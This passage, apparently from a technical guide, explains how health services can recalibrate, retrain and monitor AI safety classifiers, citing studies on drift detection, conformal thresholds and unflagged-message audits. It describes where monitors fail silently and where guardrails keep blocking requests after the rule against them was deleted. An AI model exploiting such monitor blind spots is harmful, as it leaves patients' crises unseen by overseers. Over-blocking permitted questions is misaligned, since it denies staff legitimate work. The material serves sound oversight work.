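$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prevalence}/(1-\text{new prevalence})}{\text{old prevalence}/(1-\text{old prevalence})}$$

When a classifier calibrated on a crisis line where 10% of messages are urgent is moved to a patient portal where 1% are, the prevalence odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the correction divides the odds of every score by 11. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 0.364, a probability of about 0.27. Four in five messages with this score were urgent on the crisis line, but only about one in four is urgent on the portal.

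A clinic that cannot change the scores can move the threshold instead. The threshold of 1/21 has odds of 1/20, and multiplying these by 11 gives odds of 0.55, or a score of about 0.35. Flagging uncorrected scores above about 0.35 selects the same messages as flagging corrected scores above 1/21.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance from patient data, lets outside hospitals apply this correction by entering their own resistance rate. Its developers state that the correction assumes that resistant cases look the same at every hospital, that susceptible cases do too, and that only their proportions differ. The correction doesn't change how the tool ranks cases, so it cannot make the tool better at telling resistant cases from susceptible ones.

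Correcting for prevalence assumes that harmful messages score about the same in both settings, and a new style of writing breaks that assumption. Suppose a classifier trained on doctors' notes gives a patient's "i just dont want to wake up tmrw" a score of only 0.02 because it doesn't recognise the disclosure. Correcting for a lower prevalence in the new service would reduce that score further, to about 0.002. A deployer can check for this problem by comparing the scores of labelled harmful messages from the old and new settings, which should be similar if only prevalence has changed. Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector lost most of its sensitivity between Reddit and the AI logs, so a prevalence correction alone could not have fixed it.

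The correction can even move scores in the wrong direction. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) used US high-school students' answers to a 2015 survey to build a score that estimated the chance that a student had attempted suicide in the past year. The score used questions on subjects such as bullying, sleep and drug use. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Attempts were slightly more common in 2023 than in 2015 (9.5% against 8.6%), so a prevalence correction would have raised the scores. But the scores were already too high, since students reported only about 90% as many attempts as predicted. Answers that raised the score had become more common, while students who gave a particular set of answers had become less likely to report an attempt.

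A deployer who does not know the new prevalence can estimate it by labelling a random sample of messages. Another method needs no labels. It corrects the scores using a guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this method on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option in a list. They resampled five public datasets to change only how common each class was. The method reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, but made no clear difference on the other three. Recalibrating with labelled data reduced the error much more.

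Iqbal and colleagues also note that this kind of correction cannot change a score of exactly zero. A guardrail that scores nearly every message 0 or 1 will therefore gain very little from it.

### Recalibrating the scores

Logistic recalibration uses labelled local cases to fit a new scale for the scores. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\text{-odds}_{\text{new}} = a + b \times \log\text{-odds}_{\text{old}}$$

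The intercept $a$ moves all the scores up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. A fitted slope below 1 means the original scores were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they were too close together. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.01 becomes 0.09.

The prevalence correction is a special case with a slope of 1. In the portal example, the intercept is $-\log 11$, or about −2.4. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead fits the intercept to a labelled local pilot, choosing the value that makes the average corrected score equal the share of positive cases. This would have correctly lowered the scores in the 2023 survey, because it uses the local outcomes and not just the change in prevalence.

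Ma and colleagues measured how many labels recalibration needs. For each later survey, they compared adjusting the intercept, adjusting both intercept and slope, and refitting the whole model on new data. They repeated each comparison 50 times with different samples. The table shows how often each method, given 1,000 labels, produced well-calibrated scores, meaning an intercept error of at most 0.10 and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10.

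| Survey | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Whole model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The intercept update was the simplest and the most reliable in every survey, succeeding in 92% to 100% of repetitions with 2,000 labels. But the score's slope was already close to 1 in all four surveys, so a slope adjustment had little to correct. A guardrail with overconfident scores would benefit more from a slope adjustment. In 2021, even the original intercept was acceptable, and updating with small samples mostly added random error.

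The samples of 1,000 students typically included about 80 to 115 who had attempted suicide. Where harmful messages are rarer, a hospital would have to label many more messages, or sample high-scoring ones more heavily and weight them as in the silent trial.

Recalibrating a guardrail on one collection of text may do little to improve its calibration on another. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guardrails, now several generations old, on general content. Many were overconfident, with most of their scores implying at least 90% certainty. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope, and chose the temperature using the XSTest prompts. The original Llama Guard's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percentage points on XSTest. Across all seven sets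 of prompts, including XSTest, it fell only from 28.5 to 26.3, and on one set it rose from 9.0 to 12.0.

A method that used unlabelled messages did worse still. It treats a guardrail's average score over a batch of messages as a bias and removes it. Every request in HarmBench is harmful, so a high average is correct there, and removing it raised Llama Guard 3's gap from 8.8 to 23.3 points. A crisis line with many urgent messages could have the same problem. Liu and colleagues also note that none of their methods works on closed models that do not reveal the underlying probabilities.

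Recalibration cannot fix a classifier that ranks messages wrongly. If a suicidal message scores 0.10 and a harmless one scores 0.60, the harmless message will still score higher after any recalibration with a positive slope. Any threshold that flags the suicidal message will therefore also flag the harmless one. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* makes the same point about clinical risk models, whose ranking measure does not change under this kind of recalibration.

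If a classifier ranks messages no better than chance, recalibration gives it a slope near zero and every message a score close to the local prevalence. These scores are well calibrated but can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones, so the deployer should check AUC as well as calibration. Unlike a single correction, separate corrections for, say, English and Spanish messages can change the order of messages between the two languages, though not within either one. This requires enough labelled harmful cases in both languages.

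### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit. They do not require calibrated scores, but the labelled and new cases must come from the same population.

Suppose a hospital wants its guardrail to miss at most 10% of harmful messages and has 99 labelled harmful messages, each from a different patient. If $k$ is the number of these that the guardrail misses and $n$ is the number of labelled messages, one common method requires

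$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq 0.10$$

The hospital lowers the threshold until the guardrail misses no more than nine of the 99 messages. The calculation also counts the next message as a possible miss, which gives (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 10%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled messages, so a particular set of 99 could still produce a threshold with a true miss rate somewhat above 10%.

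The guarantee also puts no limit on false flags, so if a classifier ranks messages badly, the failure shows up in the staff's workload.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied conformal methods to AI-written summaries of medical text, a task similar to output filtering. Their system flags summary sentences that the source does not support and source sentences that the summary should have included. They required it to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of summaries and, on average, to miss no more than 15% of omissions. For omissions, they used a stricter method that gives 95% confidence that the limit holds and needs at least 19 labelled documents.

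When the labelled and test documents came from the same dataset, average error rates stayed within both limits on all five datasets. Ordinary error detectors with a threshold of 0.5 exceeded the limit for unsupported sentences in five of seven tests. But meeting the limit for omissions could require a lot of reading, because the system flagged 26% of the source sentences in radiology reports and 66% in a hospital's discharge records. When a small local model scored the summaries instead, the system had to flag every summary sentence on both datasets tested.

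Bedi and colleagues then used each dataset's omission thresholds on the other four. The error rate stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. This is better than one might expect after a change of document type, but the thresholds had left room for error, with rates of only about 2% to 10% on their own datasets. The transferred thresholds were also inefficient because the researchers had chosen them to balance errors against workload on different documents. The guarantee does not apply after such a move, so a hospital that borrowed a threshold could not be sure that its error rate would stay within 15%.

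A change in document length caused a larger failure. On the discharge records, a threshold set on short documents missed unsupported sentences in 17.5% of long documents, compared with 12.7% when the researchers split the documents at random. Longer summaries give the system more chances to miss an unsupported sentence.

The guarantee also depends on whose labels define an error, and in this study they were GPT-5's. On 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the system failed to flag 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to another's. The sample is small, but it shows how a system can meet its error limit by one set of labels and still exceed it in the judgment of the doctor who uses it.

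In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what a deployer can do when the populations no longer match. They studied selective prediction, in which a classifier acts only on cases it is confident about and leaves the rest, for example for a person to decide. The data were users' requests to a software assistant, some of them outside its scope. The classifier had to be right on at least 90% of the cases it acted on. The table shows precision, the share of those cases it got right, and coverage, the share of all cases it acted on.

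| Change and remedy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30%, old thresholds | 75.3% | not stated |
| Same change, reweighted with the exact new prevalence | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Same change, reweighted with an estimated prevalence | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong, new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong, new labels | no threshold qualified | 0% |

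Reweighting adjusts the labelled cases to match the new prevalence before the threshold is reset. This corrected for the prevalence shift, but the classifier then acted on fewer than half of the cases. With an estimated prevalence, the classifier acted on more cases but missed the 90% target.

In the last two rows, the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed, as they do under policy shift. Reweighting by the content of the requests therefore cannot help. Only new labels showed which answers had become wrong. With the larger change, errors among the confident answers probably used up the whole 10% allowance. A hospital that changes its rules for urgent calls has a similar problem, because last year's labels follow the old rules however the hospital reweights them.

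Guarantees for separate groups need far more data than a single overall guarantee. A deployer may want an 80% chance of confirming that a classifier's precision is at least 90%. If the true precision is 95%, this takes 179 labelled cases that the classifier acted on, according to Priye and colleagues. Confirming it for 50 groups at once takes 450 such cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true precision is 91%. A hospital could therefore get a useful guarantee for its messages overall but have no realistic way to get one for each clinic.

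Deployers can also adjust conformal thresholds after a monitoring alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies this approach to guardrails.

### Rewriting the policy

If the correct label has changed and the guardrail takes a written policy as input, the obvious remedy is to edit the policy. Clinicians can write the new definitions, as a psychiatrist did for the severity levels in Krishnan and colleagues' study. The main risk is that the edit won't change how the guardrail classifies content.

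In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested on general content whether guardrails adjust when a rule is deleted from their policy. They took conversations that broke a rule, then deleted that rule and kept the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a guardrail trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. If a hospital deleted its rule against stating toxic doses so that its poisons specialists could ask about them, a guardrail like DynaGuard might still block most of those questions.

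This was not visible in DynaGuard's overall accuracy. It was the most accurate of the four models tested, at 81.7%, when the rules were in their original order. When the researchers shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, its accuracy fell to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

A deployer can run both tests on messages that already have labels. Each message in the deletion test has to break only the deleted rule, because the guardrail should still block a message that breaks another rule.

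Policies with exceptions are harder to apply. A hospital might allow poisons specialists to ask about toxic doses, except when a message suggests that the writer plans to take the drug. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guardrails that read policies, and found them far from reliable, especially when rules depended on one another or used newly defined concepts. Checking each rule separately improved the results. A hospital could do the same, but it would need more model calls for every message.

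### Correcting verdicts without retraining

A deployer can also leave the guardrail unchanged and add a small layer that predicts when its verdicts are wrong, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) did in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. The layer takes as input the guardrail's internal values at the moment of decision, which may contain information that the verdict does not use. One simple model estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy, and another does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If an error is more likely than not, the layer reverses the verdict.

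Sandoval and Topcu used separate models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is always a miss, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false block. The separate models agreed with the policy more often than a single shared model in all 60 comparisons.

They tested the layer on three guardrails and two collections of general conversations. GPT-5 Nano applied the deployer's policy to provide the correct labels.

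| Guardrail and dataset | Agreement with policy | Share of misses caught | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
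| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with the policy rose in all six cases, but false blocks also rose in three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the layer would increase Beaver's false blocks from about 180 to 880 per 10,000 harmless messages, even though this result looks the most impressive. When the researchers used human labels instead of GPT-5 Nano's, agreement improved in four of the six cases.

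Reversing a verdict whenever it is probably wrong treats misses and false blocks as equally bad. A clinic that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false block should reverse a "safe" verdict when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/21, and an "unsafe" verdict only when that chance exceeds 20/21. These thresholds would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones.

The layer can teach a guardrail a rule that its developers left out. The test policy prohibited an assistant from agreeing to a harmful request, even if its answer contained no harmful details. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and their sensitivity on PKU-SafeRLHF was about 12 points lower for violations of it than for violations of familiar rules. The layer reduced the difference to 1.8 points or less.

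Sandoval and Topcu also simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful content entered the traffic. They refitted the layer with up to 1,200 new labels and tested it with another 300. In 79 episodes, the layer returned to within five points of its earlier sensitivity and false-block rate, using a median of 600 labels. But the refitted layer was more sensitive than the old one on separate test data in only 44 of those 79 episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points. In many episodes, therefore, refitting did more to confirm that the system was still acceptable than to improve it.

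A deployer needs access to the guardrail's internal numbers to build this layer, which rules out most commercial services. A version that used only the guardrail's score caught fewer of the cases the guardrail had missed in every test, because the guardrail had often passed harmful content with high confidence.

### Retraining or replacing the classifier

The choice between recalibrating and retraining depends mainly on whether the classifier still ranks texts as well as it did before, which AUC measures. If AUC has not fallen in the new setting but the scores are too high or too low, recalibration is usually enough. If AUC has fallen, the classifier needs retraining to learn something new about the texts or the policy. *Learning from drops* gives similar advice for clinical prediction models, and adds that the choice should also depend on how much data is available.

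With very little data, retraining can make ranking worse. When Ma and colleagues refitted their suicide-attempt score on samples of 250 students, typically including only 19 to 27 who had attempted suicide, AUC fell by about 0.04 in each survey. Adjusting the intercept outperformed refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

That comparison may be too pessimistic about language models. Ma and colleagues retrained their model from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about language. Yang and colleagues' de-identification model, for instance, recovered most of its lost performance after training on 233 local notes.

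Even so, the number of labels needed varies widely between tasks. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels DeBERTa, an older type of language model, needed to outperform Jev, which had no training on the tasks. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for sorting one set of requests to a digital assistant. On another set of requests, it never clearly overtook Jev. A newer model with 4 billion parameters needed at most 2,500 labels on each of the five datasets, though its lead on one was marginal. A hospital could fine-tune on growing shares of its labels and stop labelling when results level off on messages not used for training.

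Invented examples may reduce the need for labels. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had language models write examples for a custom policy and debate whether each label was correct. Small models trained on these examples outperformed dedicated guardrails and leading general models. The method needs only a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples. However, a hospital would still need real patient messages for the final test, because the language models in Basu and colleagues' study did far better on invented emergencies than on real ones.

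Fine-tuning can raise a classifier's sensitivity but also make it block more harmless cases. In one episode where refitting the corrective layer had failed, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 examples. Its sensitivity rose by an average of 6.3 points, but in four of five training runs it blocked too many harmless cases. Adding a refitted corrective layer brought all five versions within the original limits. A deployer should therefore measure false blocks as well as sensitivity after training, and keep a set of older messages to check that the classifier still handles them.

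A fine-tuned classifier also produces different scores, so it needs a new threshold and possibly new calibration. The hospital should use messages from different patients for training, setting the threshold and the final test.

Replacement makes sense when a classifier still ranks local messages badly after training, or when the supplier does not allow training. The hospital can run the old and new classifiers side by side on live messages, each with its own threshold, and have clinicians label a sample of the messages the classifiers disagree on. When the classifiers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can show which one makes fewer errors. To estimate how many harmful messages the new classifier misses in total, clinicians also have to label some of the messages that both let through.

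## Monitoring a live classifier when few cases are labelled

A local test measures a classifier's performance only during the test period. Afterwards, patients may start writing differently, a clinic may add a form or the supplier may update the model, and the error rates can change without anyone noticing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes detecting changes in the data, which software can do by itself, from measuring performance, which requires correct labels that are often late, expensive or unavailable. With a crisis detector, staff label the flagged messages as they deal with them, but the unflagged messages that nobody reads stay unlabelled.

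Many hospitals do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those that did had no continuous check for drift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on live monitoring, much of it from radiology.

### What each signal can reveal

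| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text (length, language, source) | A new form, a new group of patients, messages cut short | Whether the classifier handles the new text well |
| Scores | A change in how messages score | Whether the scores are right |
| Flag rate | A sudden fault, a change in staff workload | Sensitivity |
| Overrides by staff or users | Probable false flags | Missed cases |
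| Complaints and incidents | Serious individual failures | How often failures happen |
| Random audit of unflagged messages | Missed cases and roughly how many there are | A sudden failure, until the next audit |

If staff override fewer of a classifier's flags each month, the classifier may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation at two British hospital trusts in which four readers at each accepted or rejected an AI's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted statistical model. The readers there were trainee radiologists who did the sessions around their clinical duties, so they may have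 become less careful, but they may also have learned when the AI was reliable. The researchers could not tell which because they had no correct labels for the X-rays.

Incident reports are too rare to be the main check. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that staff report few problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI has called normal. The equivalent for a guardrail is to audit a random sample of the messages it did not flag.

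### Why a steady flag rate proves little

The flag rate mixes three quantities:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\text{prevalence})$$

A fall in one can cancel a rise in another. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them harmful.

| | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
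| False-positive rate | 1% | 1.3% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 99 | 129 |
| Total flags | 189 | 189 |
| Precision | 48% | 32% |

The number of missed messages has quadrupled, but the flag count is the same. Staff might notice that fewer flags are correct, but they would see the same 60 true flags and 129 false ones if sensitivity were still 90% and only 67 harmful messages had arrived. Someone has to read unflagged messages to tell these situations apart.

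Even when the flag rate does change, it may change too little to notice. If sensitivity fell to 60% and the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, flags would drop from 189 to 159 a month. In a week with 2,500 messages, they would drop from about 47 to 40, and weekly counts often vary by seven through chance alone.

The share of conversations flagged for review can stay fairly steady even when serious failures occur. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a public information service in Germany. A separate language model rated each conversation and flagged between 8.0% and 11.6% of them for human review each month. Neurologists confirmed five critical failures among the flagged conversations and those with negative feedback.

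The neurologists then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the model had rated good, and found critical errors in four (4%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations would contain critical errors (interval about 29 to 177), so the flags probably caught only a small share of the conversations with critical errors. All four errors concerned medicines. In one, the chatbot mistook a levodopa preparation, a standard Parkinson's treatment, for a different drug.

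User feedback would not have filled the gap. Only 13% of conversations received any, and nearly all of it was positive. Negative or mixed feedback added 12 conversations to the 212 that the model had already flagged.

### Testing whether scores or texts have changed

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores, such as 500 from the month after launch and the latest 100. For every possible score $x$, the software calculates the share of each set that scored $x$ or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

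$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

If 95% of the reference messages scored 0.2 or less but only 78% of the recent ones do, $D$ is at least 0.17. With sets of 500 and 100 messages, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.15 one time in 20, so this result would usually count as a change. If the software repeats the test after every message, it has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher limit.

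A second type of test compares the texts themselves. Many classifiers first turn a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a representation, and similar texts get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of pairs of texts:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{similarity}_{\text{old, old}} + \text{similarity}_{\text{new, new}} - 2 \times \text{similarity}_{\text{old, new}}$$

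If nothing has changed, old texts resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. MMD can detect a new discharge template even if the classifier gives every copy a score of 0.02, though the scores alone might show no change.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each of 800 simulated streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrases or text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. Leong set its alarm limits by running it on streams with no such change.

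The monitor correctly detected the change in 694 of 800 streams (86.8%). With the shorter window, it detected the change after an average of 39.7 messages. The other 106 streams failed the test because the monitor raised an alarm too early or on a matching stream with no change; none failed because of a missed change. Detection speed depended on the classifier. On Singlish, the monitor took 32 messages with DeBERTa and 94 with Llama Guard. MMD detected the change in all 120 streams on which Leong tried it, at the first check after 100 new messages.

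The study tested how well the alarm detects changes in scores, not losses in accuracy, and it used no clinical data. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have given the new prompts much higher scores and set off the alarm.

The opposite problem is more serious for a health service, because a classifier can lose much of its sensitivity while the overall distribution of scores barely changes. In the example of 10,000 messages, the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% moves 30 harmful messages from above the threshold to below it. This changes the share of messages above the threshold by only 0.003, far less than the 0.15 difference that the KS test needs with sets of 500 and 100. To detect a difference of 0.003 reliably, the service would have to compare two sets of more than 400,000 messages, each covering over three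 years of traffic.

Leong also mixed a small, constant share of new prompts into ordinary traffic. The KS monitor needed a share of at least 20% to detect the change in four out of five streams. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from normal, did so with a share of 4% after about 930 messages. But that test used artificial scores. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on varied traffic was also 6.6% in one run and 100% in another, and Leong has not explained the difference.

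Varied traffic also raised the KS monitor's false-alarm rate. The rate was 4.3% on prompts like those used to set the monitor's limit, but 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the limit on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A clinic should therefore set its limits on messages from weekends, holidays and every department, because ordinary changes in traffic may otherwise trigger false alarms.

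After an alarm, Leong's system tried to correct its conformal thresholds without new labels. It trained a simple model to distinguish old texts from new ones, then gave more weight to the old texts that looked most like the new ones. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two sets perfectly. No old text looked new, so each got the same minimum weight and the correction did almost nothing. The software reported no error. When Leong condensed each representation to 32 numbers, Llama Guard's coverage on one type of change (the share of cases in which the system's set of possible labels included the correct one) rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. A deployer using this method should check that the weights differ.

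### Estimating errors without labels

If a classifier's scores are well calibrated, the sum of the scores of the unflagged messages estimates how many harmful messages it missed. For example, 9,811 unflagged messages with an average score of 0.001 should include about ten harmful ones. But if patients start to disclose suicidal thoughts in words that the classifier doesn't recognise, those messages also score close to zero, and the estimate stays at about ten.

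Average confidence can look acceptable after a classifier has stopped working. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's representations, then added a little random noise to imitate an update to the model. AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8. Real updates may change representations in other ways, so the size of the drop they would cause is uncertain.

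Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improve on simple averages by correcting a model's confidence separately for each class. This matters when harmful cases are rare, because a single correction mostly reflects the common class. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the correct label for a given input has not changed. Methods that make this assumption cannot detect policy shift. In Priye and colleagues' study of selective prediction, only new labels revealed it.

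Some changes in the data do no harm, and Kellogg and colleagues argue that general models need not get worse in a new setting, so a monitor should not treat every change as a failure. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to ignore harmless changes. It produces many slightly different versions of a model and measures how much their predictions differ from the model's usual ones. It raises an alarm if they differ more than they did on familiar data. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms in tests that included hospital records. However, the method requires a special final layer in the model, so a hospital could not add it to a guardrail it uses as a closed service.

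*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a method that works from outside the guardrail, using a second model that receives the text and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The method suits services whose privacy rules let software process messages but prevent staff from reading them. The second model learns from labelled examples in 12 public datasets and is tested on a thirteenth. The table compares always trusting the guardrail with the best version of the method, which used GPT-5.4 with ten examples in its prompt.

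| Guardrail | Right if always trusted | Right with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% |

Average gains reach about 25 percentage points, but with Qwen3Guard, the best version improved on the guardrail in only six of the 13 datasets. The comparison is also between a large model and much smaller ones. With only two possible verdicts, predicting that one is wrong means choosing the other, so a service that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message could use it as the guardrail.

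Some of the cheaper second models gave a probability that each verdict was right. On unfamiliar datasets, these probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by at least 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank verdicts and decide which to trust, and advise against using it to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. With the best rankings, 24% to 36% of verdicts could be accepted with an error rate of no more than 10%. A clinic could use such a ranking to choose extra messages for staff to read, but it would still need a random sample to count the misses. None of the 13 datasets was about health.

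### Comparing a classifier with other models

Agreement between several models is another possible signal. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford on a commercial product for detecting bleeding in brain scans. They trained five models for the same task and counted how many agreed with the product on each of 2,919 scans.

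| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, but it would have missed 138 of the product's 592 errors, or almost a quarter. Most of those scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it, and all six models misread them. Different guardrails probably miss some of the same cases too, as Basu and colleagues' tools for finding urgent messages did.

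Prevalence also affects whether the warnings are worth the effort. When the product reported no bleeding and 30% of patients had a bleed, the warnings could improve accuracy by 3.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At a prevalence of 5%, the possible gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. Unflagged messages are similar in that very few are harmful, so a service that used a second guardrail to check them should expect most of its warnings to be false.

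Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time as a sign of drift, but did not test this. Their method also requires labelled scans to train the five models. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance differed by gender, age and race. A guardrail monitor could likewise work less well for patients who write in a particular dialect.

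### An audit schedule

No automatic signal can replace reading unflagged messages, so the main decision is how many to read. For the earlier example of a service with 10,000 messages a month, about one unflagged message in 1,000 is harmful at 90% sensitivity, and about four are at 60%. The table shows how well random audits of different sizes would detect that fall in sensitivity if the service added up the results every quarter. It assumes that staff label every message correctly and spend 20 seconds on each.

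| Unflagged messages read per month | Harmful ones per quarter that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% sensitivity | Chance of an alarm at 60% sensitivity | Reading time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4% | 35% | 35 minutes |
| 300 | 3 | 7% | 71% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 | 4% | 96% | 5 hours 35 minutes |

An audit of 300 messages a month is a reasonable minimum for this service. The audit could yield more information for the same reading time if it oversampled messages that score just below the threshold and weighted the results to correct for this, as in a silent trial.

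A quarter is a long time to wait, however. The lower sensitivity would mean about 90 more missed messages in those three months. The service therefore needs quicker checks for sudden failures, even though those checks cannot measure sensitivity. A possible schedule is:

- **Every day**, software counts messages, flags and missing scores. It also reruns a fixed set of 200 labelled messages and sends one invented emergency through the whole system.
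- **Every week**, someone compares scores and text with the reference period, separately for each site and language, and looks at overrides and complaints.
- **Every month**, clinicians read 300 random unflagged messages and calculate precision from the flags that staff have dealt with.
- **Every quarter**, the service adds up the audits, has a second clinician reread every missed case and some of the harmless ones, and checks whether the labelling policy still suits its work.
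- **Every year**, it repeats the full local test.

Missing scores need a separate count because software can treat them as safe. Leong found that three reasoning models returned no valid scores for 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens each, because they used up the limit before answering. If software then fills in a default score, a broken classifier can appear to be working and finding little unsafe content.

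The fixed set shows whether the classifier itself has changed. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so the service should measure this variation first.

Running too many checks can also cause frequent false alarms. If software tests 20 independent signals a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18% of days. It would be better to set alerts only for a few signals that lead to a definite action and just record the rest.

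Clinicians should read the audit sample soon after the messages arrive. In Lange and colleagues' study, one person disclosed suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contact. The model that rated the conversations ran only after the study's 129 days were over, too late for a quick response. The service was anonymous, so nobody could have contacted the person anyway.

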